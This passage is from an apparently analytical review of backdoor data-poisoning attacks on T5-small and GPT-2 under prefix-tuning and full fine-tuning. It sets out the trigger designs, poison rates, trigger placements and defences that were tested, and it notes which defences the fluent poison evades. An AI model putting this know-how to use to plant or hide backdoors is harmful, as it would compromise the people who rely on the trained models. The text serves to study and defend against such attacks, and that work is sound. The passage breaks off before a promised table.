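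The length of the trigger may be part of the reason. The two triggers make up the same share of their inputs, but the billsum trigger has about 50 words and the xsum trigger has eight. If a prefix depends on the signal that the frozen layers carry from the trigger, 50 unusual words could be easier to detect than eight, whatever the length of the surrounding text. But bills and their summaries also differ from news articles and theirs in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate these differences.

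The abstract's claim therefore needs several conditions. The body of *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* limits it to summarisation with full fine-tuning and the trigger at the front. For completion in the same setting, the paper concludes that an attacker needs to poison at least 5% of the data. Even that overstates the attack's success, because full fine-tuning with 5% poison scored only 0.04 and 0.21 on the two completion datasets. Later summaries have dropped such conditions. The survey by Zhao and colleagues, for example, says the 2024 follow-up showed that poisoning ratios of 1 to 10% could introduce persistent adversarial behaviour, but leaves out the settings in which the attack failed.

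Seven months earlier, Chen and colleagues had already gone below 1% for generated text, reporting success rates above 90% in translation and summarisation after poisoning 0.2% of the data. Their trigger was the surname "Brunson", which they substituted for a pronoun or another name so that the sentence still read naturally. They did not use PEFT. Their summarisation dataset has 287,000 news articles, so 0.2% is about 570 examples, the same number that failed with a prefix on xsum.

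Their translation results also show that the choice of target matters. Poisoning only 0.02% of 4.5 million sentence pairs, or about 900, made an English-to-German model trained from scratch insert one chosen word with a success rate of 90%. The same poison reached only 31% on a model that had already learned to translate from clean data. Making the model produce a whole fixed sentence was harder. With 0.2% poison, it produced the sentence 39% of the time when the surname was the first word of the input, and 7% of the time in real tweets that mentioned the name. Adding training examples that combined the name with a random word raised these rates to 99.5% and 53%.

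Both groups describe their work as the first systematic study of its kind. The claim fits Chen and colleagues somewhat better, since they came first. Jiang's team added prefix-tuning and the comparison with full fine-tuning.

It is also unclear whether a percentage is the right unit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters during pre-training, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Smaller fine-tuning experiments found the same pattern. If it holds here, the percentage an attacker needs would fall as the dataset grows. The 2023 study can't test this, because it never varies the amount of clean data with the number of poisoned examples fixed. Its results do rule out a single number for all tasks and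 tuning methods, since 190 poisoned examples worked with a prefix on billsum and 570 did not on xsum.

### Prefix-tuning against full fine-tuning

Jiang's team conclude that full fine-tuning is more vulnerable than prefix-tuning in summarisation and less vulnerable in text completion. The conclusion about summarisation is sound, because full fine-tuning was at least as vulnerable as prefix-tuning in nearly every summarisation setting they tried.

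In text completion, the results depend on where the trigger goes. The team inserted it at the front, whole at a random position, or in three pieces at separate random positions. The next table gives Target Match on triggered inputs with 5% of the data poisoned, listing the prefix-tuning score first and the full fine-tuning score second.

| Dataset | At the front | Whole, random position | In pieces |
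|---|---|---|---|
| billsum | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| xsum | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| wikitext-2 | 0.98 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.61 | 0.91 / 0.42 |
| aeslc | 0.79 / 0.21 | 0.40 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.66 |

The largest gap, 0.98 for prefix-tuning against 0.04 for full fine-tuning on wikitext, holds only for a trigger at the front. Full fine-tuning reaches 0.61 on the same dataset when the trigger is at a random position. On the emails, a trigger at a random position works better under full fine-tuning, although the paper describes prefix-tuning as the more vulnerable method at 5% poison or less. At 10% poison, triggers at random positions work better under full fine-tuning on both datasets, by 0.99 to 0.96 on wikitext and by 0.94 to 0.54 on the emails.

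The learning rate may matter more than the trigger's distance from the place where the medical passage should begin. In a Wikipedia block, that distance is some 500 tokens for a trigger at the front and shorter on average for one placed at random. But full fine-tuning shows the same weakness on emails of 128 tokens, while prefix-tuning on those emails does better with the trigger at the front than at a random position. The learning rate was 500 times smaller for full fine-tuning, whose success was still rising steeply between 5 and 10% poison. The team used a single learning rate for each method, so these results don't show whether training longer or at a higher learning rate would have closed the gap.

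The wikitext figures are also less certain than they look. The team report averages and spreads over three runs, but on wikitext the spread is zero to four decimal places for every measure on clean text, at every poison percentage. The only spreads above zero come from randomly placed triggers, where the test inputs can change. Independent training runs would be very unlikely to agree so exactly. It looks as if the team evaluated one trained model three times, or trained three identical ones. The fall from 0.98 to 0.82 when the poison doubles, which contradicts the general pattern, may therefore be due to chance in training a single model.

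Scores sometimes varied widely between runs. On the emails with 5% poison and the trigger at the front, prefix-tuning scored 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Two runs near 1.0 and one near 0.4 would give these figures.

Experiments on classifiers don't produce a simple ranking either, because updating all the weights makes it easier both to implant a new backdoor and to remove an existing one. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, poisoned a sentiment dataset without changing any labels, and the attack succeeded 99.23% of the time after full fine-tuning but only 15.51% with LoRA. *SCOUT* (2025) also reports higher attack success with full fine-tuning than with parameter-efficient methods. The order reverses if the backdoor is already in the base model. In one test with LLaMA, *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*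 (2024) reports that the attack worked 100% of the time after LoRA or prompt-tuning, but only 14.19% of the time after full fine-tuning.

### Effects on clean inputs

Poisoning barely changed GPT-2's perplexity on clean text. On wikitext, perplexity stayed between 25.5 and 25.8 for both tuning methods at every poison percentage. Poisoning hurt the summarisers more. With the trigger at the front, the prefix-tuned model's ROUGE-1 on billsum fell from 0.490 to between 0.457 and 0.463, and the fully fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 on xsum fell from 0.326 to about 0.298.

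The team attribute the drop to the growing share of poisoned data, but on xsum the drop doesn't grow with that share. The fully fine-tuned model scores about the same with 1% poison as with 10%. The prefix-tuned model loses about 0.01 at every percentage, including 1%, where it didn't learn the backdoor at all. Some other difference between the poisoned runs and the clean baseline could be responsible. Whatever the cause, a victim who has only the poisoned model has no clean baseline to compare it with.

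Target Match on clean inputs measures more directly whether the backdoor activates without the trigger. With the trigger at the front, it never exceeds 0.004 on either summarisation dataset. With the whole trigger at a random position in the bill, it rises to 0.045 for the prefix-tuned model at 5% poison, so the model outputs the medical passage for roughly one clean bill in 22. In the same setting, success on triggered bills falls to 0.51.

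Truncation could explain both, because software commonly cuts off inputs at a maximum length and a trigger placed late in a long bill might never reach the model. The team give no input limit for the summarisation datasets, so this is a guess, but success with randomly placed triggers does seem to have a ceiling. On billsum, full fine-tuning scores 0.68 with 5% poison and 0.66 with 10%. On the much shorter xsum articles, it scores 0.97 at all three percentages, and so does prefix-tuning at 5 and 10%. If the attack fails on inputs that have lost their trigger, more poison would not help. Splitting the trigger into three pieces makes it more likely that one survives, and on billsum this raises the full fine-tuning scores to 0.84 and 0.92.

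Truncation in the training data would cause the leak. If it cuts the trigger from a poisoned bill, the bill still has a medical passage as its summary, so it trains the model to write the passage when no trigger is present.

### Attack perplexity and sneaky perplexity

Target Match can vary with the method used to pick each token. For the completion tasks, the team added two measures that don't require the model to generate text. Attack perplexity is the model's perplexity on a test input with the trigger inserted and the medical passage appended. Sneaky perplexity is its perplexity on the same text without the trigger. The team interprets low attack perplexity as a sign of a successful attack and high sneaky perplexity as a sign of a stealthy one.

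These are the results on wikitext with the trigger at the front:

| | Unpoisoned | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning: attack perplexity | 35.50 | 11.94 | 11.39 | 11.32 |
| Prefix-tuning: sneaky perplexity | 31.97 | 13.43 | 12.84 | 12.60 |
| Prefix-tuning: Target Match, triggered | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Prefix-tuning: Target Match, clean | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
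| Full fine-tuning: attack perplexity | 36.55 | 11.81 | 11.45 | 11.32 |
| Full fine-tuning: sneaky perplexity | 33.45 | 12.96 | 12.68 | 12.51 |
| Full fine-tuning: Target Match, triggered | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Full fine-tuning: Target Match, clean | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

With 1% poison, the model almost never writes the medical terms on clean inputs, even though sneaky perplexity falls from 31.97 to 13.43. This drop means that the medical passage has become far more probable after ordinary Wikipedia text with no trigger in it. Judged by perplexity alone, this would be a serious leak, and none of the poisoned models would be stealthy.

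The two findings are compatible because perplexity measures how well the model predicts each token given the correct tokens before it. A model that has memorised the passage can predict nearly all of it, even if it would never begin the passage itself. Whether it begins the passage depends on the first token or two, which have very little weight in the average.

The email dataset allows a rough check. Each email has 128 tokens, and GPT-2's perplexity on clean emails is about 26.7 after prefix-tuning with 1% poison. Suppose the passage takes 75 tokens and the model predicts every one of them with certainty. If the score covers the whole text, as the definition suggests, it comes to

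$$\exp\Big(\frac{128\times\ln 26.7}{128+75}\Big)\approx 7.9$$

The reported perplexities are 8.2 with the trigger and 8.3 without it, so the model seems to have almost memorised the passage in both cases. Even if the model gave the passage's first token a probability of only 1 in 20,000 without the trigger, the perplexity would still be no higher than about 8.3. A low sneaky perplexity is therefore consistent with a backdoor that almost never activates without the trigger.

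Attack perplexity has the same weakness as a measure of success. With 1% poison on wikitext, it is slightly lower for full fine-tuning than for prefix-tuning, although Target Match on triggered inputs is 0.001 for full fine-tuning and 0.16 for prefix-tuning. At 10%, both methods have an attack perplexity of 11.32, but their success differs greatly. The fully fine-tuned models have learned the wording but often have not learned when to use it.

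The completion objective may encourage this. In summarisation, training scores only the output, so every scored token in a poisoned example belongs to the medical passage. In completion, training also scores the input text, so the passage is a small part of a long scored Wikipedia block, and the point where the model must start the passage is a smaller part still. The model is also trained to predict the Mars sentence, so some of the fall in attack perplexity may come from better prediction of the trigger rather than the target.

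Most of the drop in sneaky perplexity therefore comes from memorised wording. A real leak does appear with more poison. For the prefix-tuned model on wikitext, Target Match on clean inputs rises to 0.010 and then 0.034, while sneaky perplexity hardly changes. The memorised wording could still reveal the attack, because anyone who typed the first few words of the passage into a poisoned model would probably get the rest without finding the trigger. But they would first have to guess that a model trained on Wikipedia articles or office emails had memorised a passage about tumour lysis syndrome.

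## How the number of virtual tokens and the trigger's length, content and position change the attack

The attacker chooses the trigger but not the number of virtual tokens, which the victim chooses. The 2023 experiments used only one number per dataset. In July 2024, Jiang and colleagues varied the main factors one at a time. They used prefix-tuning throughout and the same four datasets, with the same medical passage as the target output. They trained GPT-2 for 20 epochs, as before, and T5-small for 10 instead of 20, again with a learning rate of 0.01.

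| What varied | Trigger | Virtual tokens | Poison percentage | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of virtual tokens | Mars, or a single "cf" | 20 to 80 | 5% | Front |
| Length of the trigger | Repeated "cf", whole or shortened | 50 | 1 to 10% | Front |
| Content of the trigger | Repeated "cf" or Mars, equally long | 50 | 1 to 10% | Front |
| Position of the trigger | Mars | 50 | 1 to 10% | Front, random, or in pieces |

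The results are mostly graphs, and the text quotes only rounded figures from them.

### From 20 to 80 virtual tokens

With the Mars trigger, more virtual tokens made the attack much more successful.

| Dataset | Target Match with 20 virtual tokens | Target Match with a longer prefix | Quality on clean inputs, 20 to 80 virtual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| billsum | About 20% | Close to 100% above 40 | ROUGE-1 between 0.43 and 0.46 |
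| wikitext | About 20% | About 80% at 80 | Perplexity between 25 and 26 |
| aeslc | About 0% | Almost 100% at 80 | Perplexity falls from above 28 to 25 |

With a longer prefix, ROUGE-1 on clean xsum articles rose from 0.25 to about 0.26. Jiang and colleagues describe clean quality as relatively stable, which is fair for three of the datasets, but on the emails it improved, with perplexity falling by more than a tenth. The longer prefix also didn't make the backdoor's medical terms more common in summaries of clean billsum bills, where they appeared less often as the prefix grew.

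The team's explanation is that a longer prefix gives the model more capacity to tell triggered inputs from clean ones and to remember what the trigger should produce. Too little memory seems unlikely to be the problem. The medical passage is perhaps 75 tokens long, and each token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes less than 16 bits to specify, so the passage takes about 1,200 bits. A prefix of 20 virtual tokens on the smallest GPT-2 has 368,640 parameters.

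In the 2023 experiments, a prefix of 20 virtual tokens on wikitext reached a Target Match of 0.98, while the 2024 run with the same poison percentage, learning rate, number of epochs and trigger position reached only about 0.2. The main known difference is that the Mars trigger had 13 words in 2023 and seven in 2024. The short prefix could evidently store the passage, so the 2024 run probably scored low because the shorter trigger was harder to detect. Some of the gap could still be chance, because the 2023 figure seems to come from a single trained model and the 2024 paper doesn't say how many runs it used.

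Another possibility is that a short prefix needed longer training or a different learning rate. The team used the same learning rate for every prefix length.

### Whether a shorter prefix would protect the user

If a model performs its task as well with 20 virtual tokens as with 80, a cautious user could choose 20, leaving fewer trainable parameters for learning the backdoor. *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* reports the quality of unpoisoned models at several prefix lengths, from which readers can roughly estimate how much quality a shorter prefix loses.

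| Dataset and measure | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| billsum, ROUGE-1 (higher is better) | – | 0.470 | 0.497 | – | 0.495 |
| xsum, ROUGE-1 (higher is better) | – | 0.185 | 0.270 | 0.273 | 0.274 |
| wikitext-2, perplexity (lower is better) | 25.39 | 25.42 | 25.51 | 25.36 | – |
| aeslc, perplexity (lower is better) | 27.39 | – | 26.60 | 26.55 | 26.60 |

On wikitext, shortening the prefix does not hurt performance. On the emails, going from 80 virtual tokens to 20 raises perplexity by about 3%, a small loss if it cuts the attack's success rate from almost 100% to zero. On billsum, going from 50 to 30 already lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.027, and even with 20 virtual tokens, about one triggered bill in five would still produce the medical text.

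The xsum figures are harder to use because the two papers' results conflict. An unpoisoned model with 30 virtual tokens scored 0.185 in the 2023 paper, but the poisoned models in the 2024 paper scored about 0.25 or more at every length from 20 tokens up, after half as many epochs. Poisoning shouldn't improve summaries, but a bad training run in 2023 would explain the difference. If that is what happened, a short prefix lowers summary quality on news articles much less than the table implies.

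A short prefix might stop an attacker who uses a short trigger, but users can't rely on it as a defence, because an attacker can add words to the trigger without knowing anything about the victim's settings. The 2023 wikitext attack succeeded against 20 virtual tokens with six more words in the trigger. A seven-word trigger reached only 80% even with four times as many virtual tokens.

Users who don't suspect an attack will probably choose a number of virtual tokens at which it works. In 2023, the team looked for the number at which clean quality stops improving and arrived at 50 on three of the four datasets. On billsum, the 2024 attack was already close to its maximum with 50 virtual tokens.

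### The length of the trigger

A trigger of eight words is conspicuous in a short email and easy to miss in a long bill. Jiang and colleagues therefore measure the trigger length ratio $R$. If $\tau$ is the trigger and $D'$ is the set of clean examples that the attacker will poison,

$$R=\frac{\#\text{tokens}(\tau)}{\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x\in D'}\#\text{tokens}(x)}$$

Tokens here are words and punctuation marks, so the ratio doesn't depend on the attacked model's vocabulary. On xsum, the 2024 trigger is "Mars is the fourth planet and the furthest terrestrial planet from the Sun.", which has 13 words and a full stop. At a 1% poisoning rate, $R$ is 3.27%. The average article therefore has about 14 / 0.0327 ≈ 430 tokens, and a single "cf" would have an $R$ of about 0.23%.

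An attacker who has only a sample of the data can estimate $R$ quite well. Across five random draws of 1% of xsum, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points.

The 2023 formula instead computes a ratio for each training input and averages them. The two formulas give the same value when all inputs are equally long. Otherwise the 2023 formula gives a higher value, because it gives short inputs more weight. For a trigger of 8 tokens and two inputs of 100 and 700 tokens, the 2023 formula gives (8% + 1.14%) / 2 = 4.57%, while the 2024 formula gives 8 / 400 = 2%.

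| Dataset | Mars trigger in 2023 | $R$ in 2023 | Mars trigger in 2024 | $R$ in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billsum | Three sentences | 3.99% | The same | 3.4% |
| xsum | 8 words | 3.92% | 13 words | 3.3% |
| wikitext | 13 words | 6.29% | 7 words | 3.6% |
| aeslc | 3 words | 6.05% | The same | 3.9% |

On xsum, the trigger grew by five words, but its reported $R$ fell. By the 2024 formula, the old eight-word trigger would have an $R$ of about 9 / 430 = 2.1%. This may help explain why, in 2023, 1% poison produced a nearly perfect backdoor in the prefix on billsum and none on xsum. The reported $R$ values for the two datasets were almost equal, but by the 2024 formula the xsum trigger was much shorter relative to its inputs than the billsum trigger.

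The wikitext values can be compared directly because every input is a block of the same number of GPT-2 tokens. Both papers' ratios imply blocks of about 222 words, which would fit 256 GPT-2 tokens better than the 512 stated in 2023. The email values are harder to explain. The trigger is the same and the team cut the emails to 128 tokens, so the two definitions should give nearly the same values. Perhaps the team measured the emails before cutting them in one paper and afterwards in the other.

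To test length itself, Jiang and colleagues made triggers by repeating only "cf" until they matched the Mars trigger's $R$ on each dataset. They then removed repetitions, down to a quarter of the original length, where $R$ is slightly under 1%.

On billsum, the quarter-length trigger had the lowest success, the lowest ROUGE on clean bills and the most medical terms in clean summaries of the three versions at every poison percentage. The full-length trigger was best on all three measures. On wikitext and the emails, success was almost zero with the quarter-length trigger and again highest with the full-length one, though clean quality and stealth hardly varied.

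The email result adds less than it seems to because the full trigger for that dataset is only "cf cf cf". A quarter of that is at most one "cf", so the test largely repeats the earlier one with a single rare word. The billsum version is a better test because its shortened trigger still has over a dozen repetitions. Its leak into clean summaries resembles the leak from a single "cf". A longer trigger seems to improve stealth as well as success, presumably because it makes bills with the trigger easier for the prefix to distinguish from those without it.

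These tests can't show whether the ratio of trigger length to bill length matters or just the number of words in the trigger. Removing repetitions from the trigger lowers both by the same factor because the bills don't change. Shortening the bills while keeping the trigger fixed could separate the two effects.

Other experiments also found that longer triggers tend to work better. *BadPrompt* varied the trigger from one to six tokens on five classification datasets, and attack success tended to rise with length while clean accuracy stayed about the same. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) planted a backdoor in Marco-o1, a reasoning model, to make it skip its step-by-step thinking. Its triggers were 20 to 80 random tokens long, and success generally improved with length while clean behaviour remained fairly stable. But that study poisoned 10 to 90% of the data, far more than an outsider could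 plausibly slip into someone else's dataset. Longer triggers are also more likely to be detected.

### Repeated "cf" against sentences about Mars

With equal values of $R$, 50 virtual tokens and the trigger at the front, repeated "cf" worked about as well as the Mars sentences on both summarisation datasets, so "cf" is no worse a signal there than English words if it is repeated enough. On wikitext and the emails, the Mars sentences succeeded more often. Clean quality and stealth differed little between the two triggers on any dataset.

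The paper doesn't explain why the trigger's content mattered only for text completion. The triggers in that task are very short, so each word matters more. "Mars fourth planet" gives the frozen model three distinct words, while "cf cf cf" repeats one word. In the long triggers for bills, the number of repetitions may make up for the lack of variety. But the two tasks also use different models, and GPT-2 might handle repeated fragments worse than T5-small does.

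In experiments on reasoning models, by contrast, *To Think or Not to Think* found that random token sequences made more effective triggers than the alternatives it tried, and attributed this to their distinctive statistical patterns. Random tokens are varied as well as rare, so they may have the advantages of both designs.

Jiang and colleagues also proposed that a trigger sentence works better when its subject is unrelated to the inputs, because the model can more easily distinguish it from the surrounding text. They say their experiments verify this, but the Mars sentences and "cf" are both unrelated to congressional bills, so comparing them doesn't test the claim. A proper test would compare the Mars sentences with equally long sentences on a subject that bills do cover, such as farm subsidies.

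An attacker has a practical reason to prefer sentence triggers anyway, because a reader or a simple grammar check would easily catch dozens of "cf"s at the top of a bill.

### Front, random position or pieces

For this comparison, the team used the Mars trigger, 50 virtual tokens and the same three placements as in 2023. They thought scattering the trigger's pieces might give the model more chances to detect one, but a whole trigger might attract more attention because it is longer.

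Placing the trigger at the front worked best overall. On billsum, xsum and the emails, splitting the trigger into pieces came second and inserting it whole at a random position came last, and this ranking became clearer as the poison percentage rose. On billsum, random placement also gave the worst clean summaries and the most leakage, especially above 5% poison. Both papers report this.

If truncation explains the 2023 results on billsum, we can roughly estimate how many pieces of the trigger it takes to activate the backdoor. At 5% poison, full fine-tuning missed a randomly placed trigger on 32% of bills. Suppose truncation had removed the trigger from all of them. At least one of three scattered pieces would then survive in $1-0.32^3\approx97\%$ of bills, and at least two in about 76%. The score with pieces was 0.84, between these two figures, so one piece seems to have been enough for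 some bills but not for all.

Truncation is a weaker explanation for the emails, because they are short. Triggers at the front may work better there because they always start at the same position, and GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the vector for the word there. Models can learn backdoors from positional information. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, without inserting any words, and reports high success across models of different sizes and close to 100% at a poisoning rate of about 5%.

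*BadTemplate* (2026) compared three places in a sentence for a one-word trigger and found the end most effective and the middle least. That attack involves no training and instead hides an instruction in the chat template, the file that formats a conversation before the model processes it. The weakness of the middle fits Jiang's results with random placement, but neither Jiang paper tested putting every trigger at the end. Neither tested whether a model that has learned the trigger at the front still reacts when it appears elsewhere, which an attacker who has to rely on other people's documents to carry the trigger would need to know.

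### Why the two papers disagree about text completion

*Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* concludes that scattering pieces of the trigger through the input generally works best for text completion, while the 2024 paper finds that placing the trigger at the front works best. The papers also differ in the number of epochs, the definition of $R$, the length of the trigger and the number of virtual tokens, any of which could explain the disagreement.

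The number of epochs and the definition of $R$ can't explain why the rankings differ between the two years. The number of epochs changed only for summarisation, and the definition of $R$ affects how the team describes a trigger, not what the model learns from it. The trigger and the number of virtual tokens can't explain the difference on the emails either, because both years used the trigger "Mars fourth planet" and a prefix of 50 virtual tokens.

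Chance could well be the explanation. With 5% poison, the 2023 score on the emails for the trigger at the front looked like the average of two very good runs and one poor one. With 10% poison, the score was 0.86 for the trigger at the front, with a standard deviation of 0.19, and 0.98 for the trigger split into pieces. The figures for the front again fit two very good runs, at almost exactly 1, and one poor one, at about 0.6. The leakage figures show the same pattern. With 10% poison, they fit two models that never produced the medical terms on clean emails and one that did so about 4% of the time.

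If so, putting the trigger at the front worked better than splitting it into pieces in most runs even in 2023, and one bad run pulled its average below that of the pieces. Anyone who trained only one model per setting would probably have ranked the front first. The 2024 ranking may therefore describe the typical outcome better, while the 2023 averages show that front placement sometimes fails. An attacker who can't repeat the victim's training might reasonably prefer pieces because they work more consistently.

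On wikitext, the trigger shrank from 13 words to seven and the prefix grew from 20 virtual tokens to 50. The shorter trigger should weaken the attack most when the trigger is split into pieces, since each piece is now only two or three words long. In 2023, the pieces included "and the furthest terrestrial planet", which is very unlikely to appear in a text by chance.

But the 2023 wikitext rankings are weak evidence, because they probably rest on one trained model per setting and pieces moved from last with 5% poison to first with 10%. Jiang and colleagues don't list wikitext among the datasets on which the 2024 order is clear, so the 2023 and 2024 results may not disagree about wikitext.

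### What a prefix can learn in theory

A theoretical limit on prefix-tuning may explain why a prefix might need a long trigger when full fine-tuning doesn't. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that prefix-tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, and that a prefix cannot change how the model divides its attention among the real words of the input (the relative attention pattern over the content).

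For a single attention head, this follows from the formula for the weights. A position with query $q$ gives the word at position $j$ the weight

$$a_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{i\in\text{content}}e^{q\cdot k_i}+\sum_{i\in\text{prefix}}e^{q\cdot k_i}}$$

The prefix appears only in the denominator, which is the same for every word, so the ratio of the weights of two input words $j$ and $l$ is $e^{q\cdot(k_j-k_l)}$, whatever the prefix contains.

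If the frozen model gives the trigger's words the same attention as other words, the trigger's share of the attention that goes to real words equals its share of the text. In a news article, that is about 0.2% for a single "cf" and 3% for the 13-word Mars sentence. The prefix can't raise this share, but full fine-tuning can, because it also changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

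This explanation fits the billsum results with "cf", both single and repeated, but no one has tested it on the Jiang models. It holds exactly only in the first layer. In later layers, the prefix has already changed the vectors used to compute queries and keys, so it can influence attention indirectly.

The same algebra suggests that extra virtual tokens let the prefix add different vectors depending on whether the query carries a trace of the trigger. The prefix's contribution at each position is a weighted average of the virtual tokens' value vectors, and the weights depend on the query. With one virtual token, the prefix can only add more or less of the same vector.

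*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that prompt tuning a single-layer transformer can't fit some datasets, however many virtual tokens the prompt has. Its example has two inputs that share a token but need different outputs. A backdoor similarly requires different outputs for the clean and triggered versions of a bill, which share almost all their text. T5-small and GPT-2 have more layers, and the Mars results show that they can produce these different outputs.

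Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that, for transformers with any number of layers, the number of input-output pairs a model can reliably memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and that each transformer has a ceiling that no prompt length can overcome. Their analysis covers vectors placed before the input, not prefix-tuning's separate vectors in every layer. It is compatible with attack success rising and then levelling off as the prompt gets longer, but it can't predict where the levelling off occurs. A backdoor with one fixed target also needs far less memory than a long list of unrelated pairs.

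In a small experiment, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) trained a network to predict flips of coins with random biases, then tried to adapt it to data from just two possible coins. Trained prefixes improved its predictions but could not make them optimal. Methods that change the weights are more flexible because they can alter how the network updates its internal state. A victim's model also has to distinguish between two cases, input with the trigger and input without it, though a sentence about Mars is much stronger evidence than a few coin flips.

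### Larger models

No published work appears to repeat the prefix-length comparison on a larger text-generating model. The nearest evidence comes from classification with LoRA, where attacks that succeed under full fine-tuning often fail. Zhao and colleagues overcame this by fully fine-tuning a small poisoned model, then training the large model to imitate its internal features while updating only the PEFT parameters. Its success rate approached 100% in several settings. But the attacker has to control the training, so this method wouldn't help someone who only supplies data.

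The thresholds from T5-small and GPT-2 are unlikely to be the same for larger models. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, prefix-tuning has 262,144 parameters per virtual token, 14 times as many as in the smallest GPT-2. A larger frozen model may also represent an odd sentence more distinctly before any tuning. Both differences would tend to make the trigger easier to detect with a short prefix, so using only 20 virtual tokens could well hinder the attack less on a modern model than it did in the 2024 wikitext experiments.

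## Two defences tested on the same poisoned data

In their 2024 study, Jiang and colleagues tested two existing defences on the four datasets, using both the Mars sentences and repeated "cf" as triggers. One defence filters the training data before fine-tuning, and the other deletes suspicious words from each input when the model is in use. The paper reports how much of the poison each defence finds, but these figures are meaningful only when compared with what random guessing would find.

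### Filtering by perplexity

An n-gram model estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it. As in CC-Net, a pipeline for cleaning web text, the team used a 5-gram model, which looks back four words. They dropped the 10% of training examples with the highest perplexity under this model. They never poisoned more than 10% of the data, so the filter would have removed all the poison if every poisoned example had scored higher than every clean one.

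The table gives the share of poisoned examples that the filter caught, as a range over poison percentages from 1 to 10%.

| Dataset | Mars sentences | Repeated "cf" |
|---|---|---|
| billsum | 9–10% | 60–70% |
| xsum | 7–9% | 20–21% |
| wikitext | 4–8% | 5–8% |
| aeslc | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Dropping a random 10% of the examples would catch 10% of the poison on average. The filter never does better than that with Mars sentences, and it does far worse on the emails. At 5% poison, about 290 emails are poisoned. Random dropping would catch about 29 of them, but the filter caught almost none. Using the filter there leaves the victim slightly worse off, because nearly everything it discards is clean and the poison percentage rises from 5% to about 5.6%.

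The filter fails on Mars sentences because they are ordinary English, and a model that uses only the previous four words can't detect that they are unrelated to the bill that follows. Why the filter does worse than chance is less clear. If it scored the medical passage along with the email, adding the same 41 words to every poisoned email would make their scores more alike, and few would be extreme enough to reach the top 10%.

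Repeated "cf" is easier to detect, at least in bills. Log-perplexity is an average over all the words, so if the trigger makes up 3.4% of the text and each trigger word scores, say, 10 nats above normal, log-perplexity rises by about 0.34, which raises perplexity by 40%. The trigger's share is about the same in xsum, but the filter caught only a fifth of the poison there. Perhaps a 40% rise stands out in bills because their style is so uniform, while news articles vary more.

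Removing even 70% of the poisoned examples may not be enough. When 10% of billsum is poisoned, the filter leaves about 570 of the 1,900 poisoned bills, which make up 3.3% of the remaining data. In the 2023 experiments, poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a nearly perfect backdoor with the Mars trigger. The team didn't retrain any model on the filtered data, so it didn't measure how often the attack still works.

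They also left testing stronger language models as scorers to future work. A neural model might detect the change of subject after the Mars sentences, though it might also start to predict "cf" after a few repetitions and score the rest as unsurprising. Results from other attacks suggest that detection depends heavily on how odd the poison looks. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of its poisoned pre-training texts as low quality, but nobody had tried to make those texts look natural. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the poisoned examples were fluent, on-topic pairs of instructions and responses. Three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge usually found none of them. The best configuration had an F1 of 0.378, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of poison caught and the share of flagged examples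 that are poisoned.

The Jiang examples fall between these cases. The bill and the medical passage are each fine on their own, but one is plainly not a summary of the other. A judge that read both together would probably flag the mismatch, which a 5-gram model can't do.

### Why ONION was left out

ONION is a well-known defence against inserted trigger words. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that it relies on the sharp rise in perplexity when a meaningless word is added to a text. The defence deletes each word in turn, recomputes the perplexity with GPT-2, and treats a large drop as a sign that the deleted word was a trigger.

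Jiang and colleagues gave two reasons for not testing ONION. First, the computation it needs grows with the square of the input's length, since a text of $n$ words needs about $n$ runs of GPT-2 on texts of about $n$ words. The reported trigger length ratio implies that an average bill has about 1,700 words and punctuation marks, so checking the billsum training set would take over 30 million runs. Second, ONION tests one word at a time, and deleting "planet" from a sentence about Mars barely changes the perplexity because the rest of the sentence remains.

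Later tests mostly support the second reason. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied ONION to a Llama-2-7B model they had fine-tuned with LoRA on poisoned question-answering data. When the trigger was a sentence, the attack still worked 83 to 97% of the time on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, success fell from 50% to 1%. ONION also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 9 to 16 points.

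More surprisingly, ONION failed on the same three datasets when the attackers inserted four rare words at once, including "cf", even though it was built to stop rare-word triggers. The attack success rate stayed above 91%. Deleting one of the four words leaves three others to keep the perplexity high.

### Deleting the words that get the most attention

In *IMBERT*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed the run-time defence for classifiers based on the encoder model BERT. A backdoored classifier relies heavily on the trigger, so they used its internals to find the words it relies on most. One version scores each token by the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's vector. The other uses the average attention the token receives from all the tokens in the text. Both versions then delete the $K$ tokens with the highest scores.

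Jiang and colleagues adapted the attention version, using the decoder's attention to the encoder's output for T5-small and the attention within the model's single stack for GPT-2. They set $K$ to the exact number of tokens in the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know.

If the defence removed $K$ tokens at random, it would find a share of the trigger equal to the trigger's share of the text. That share is between 3 and 4% on every dataset according to the reported length ratios, though these count words and the defence counts the model's tokens. The next table gives the average share of trigger tokens that the defence found.

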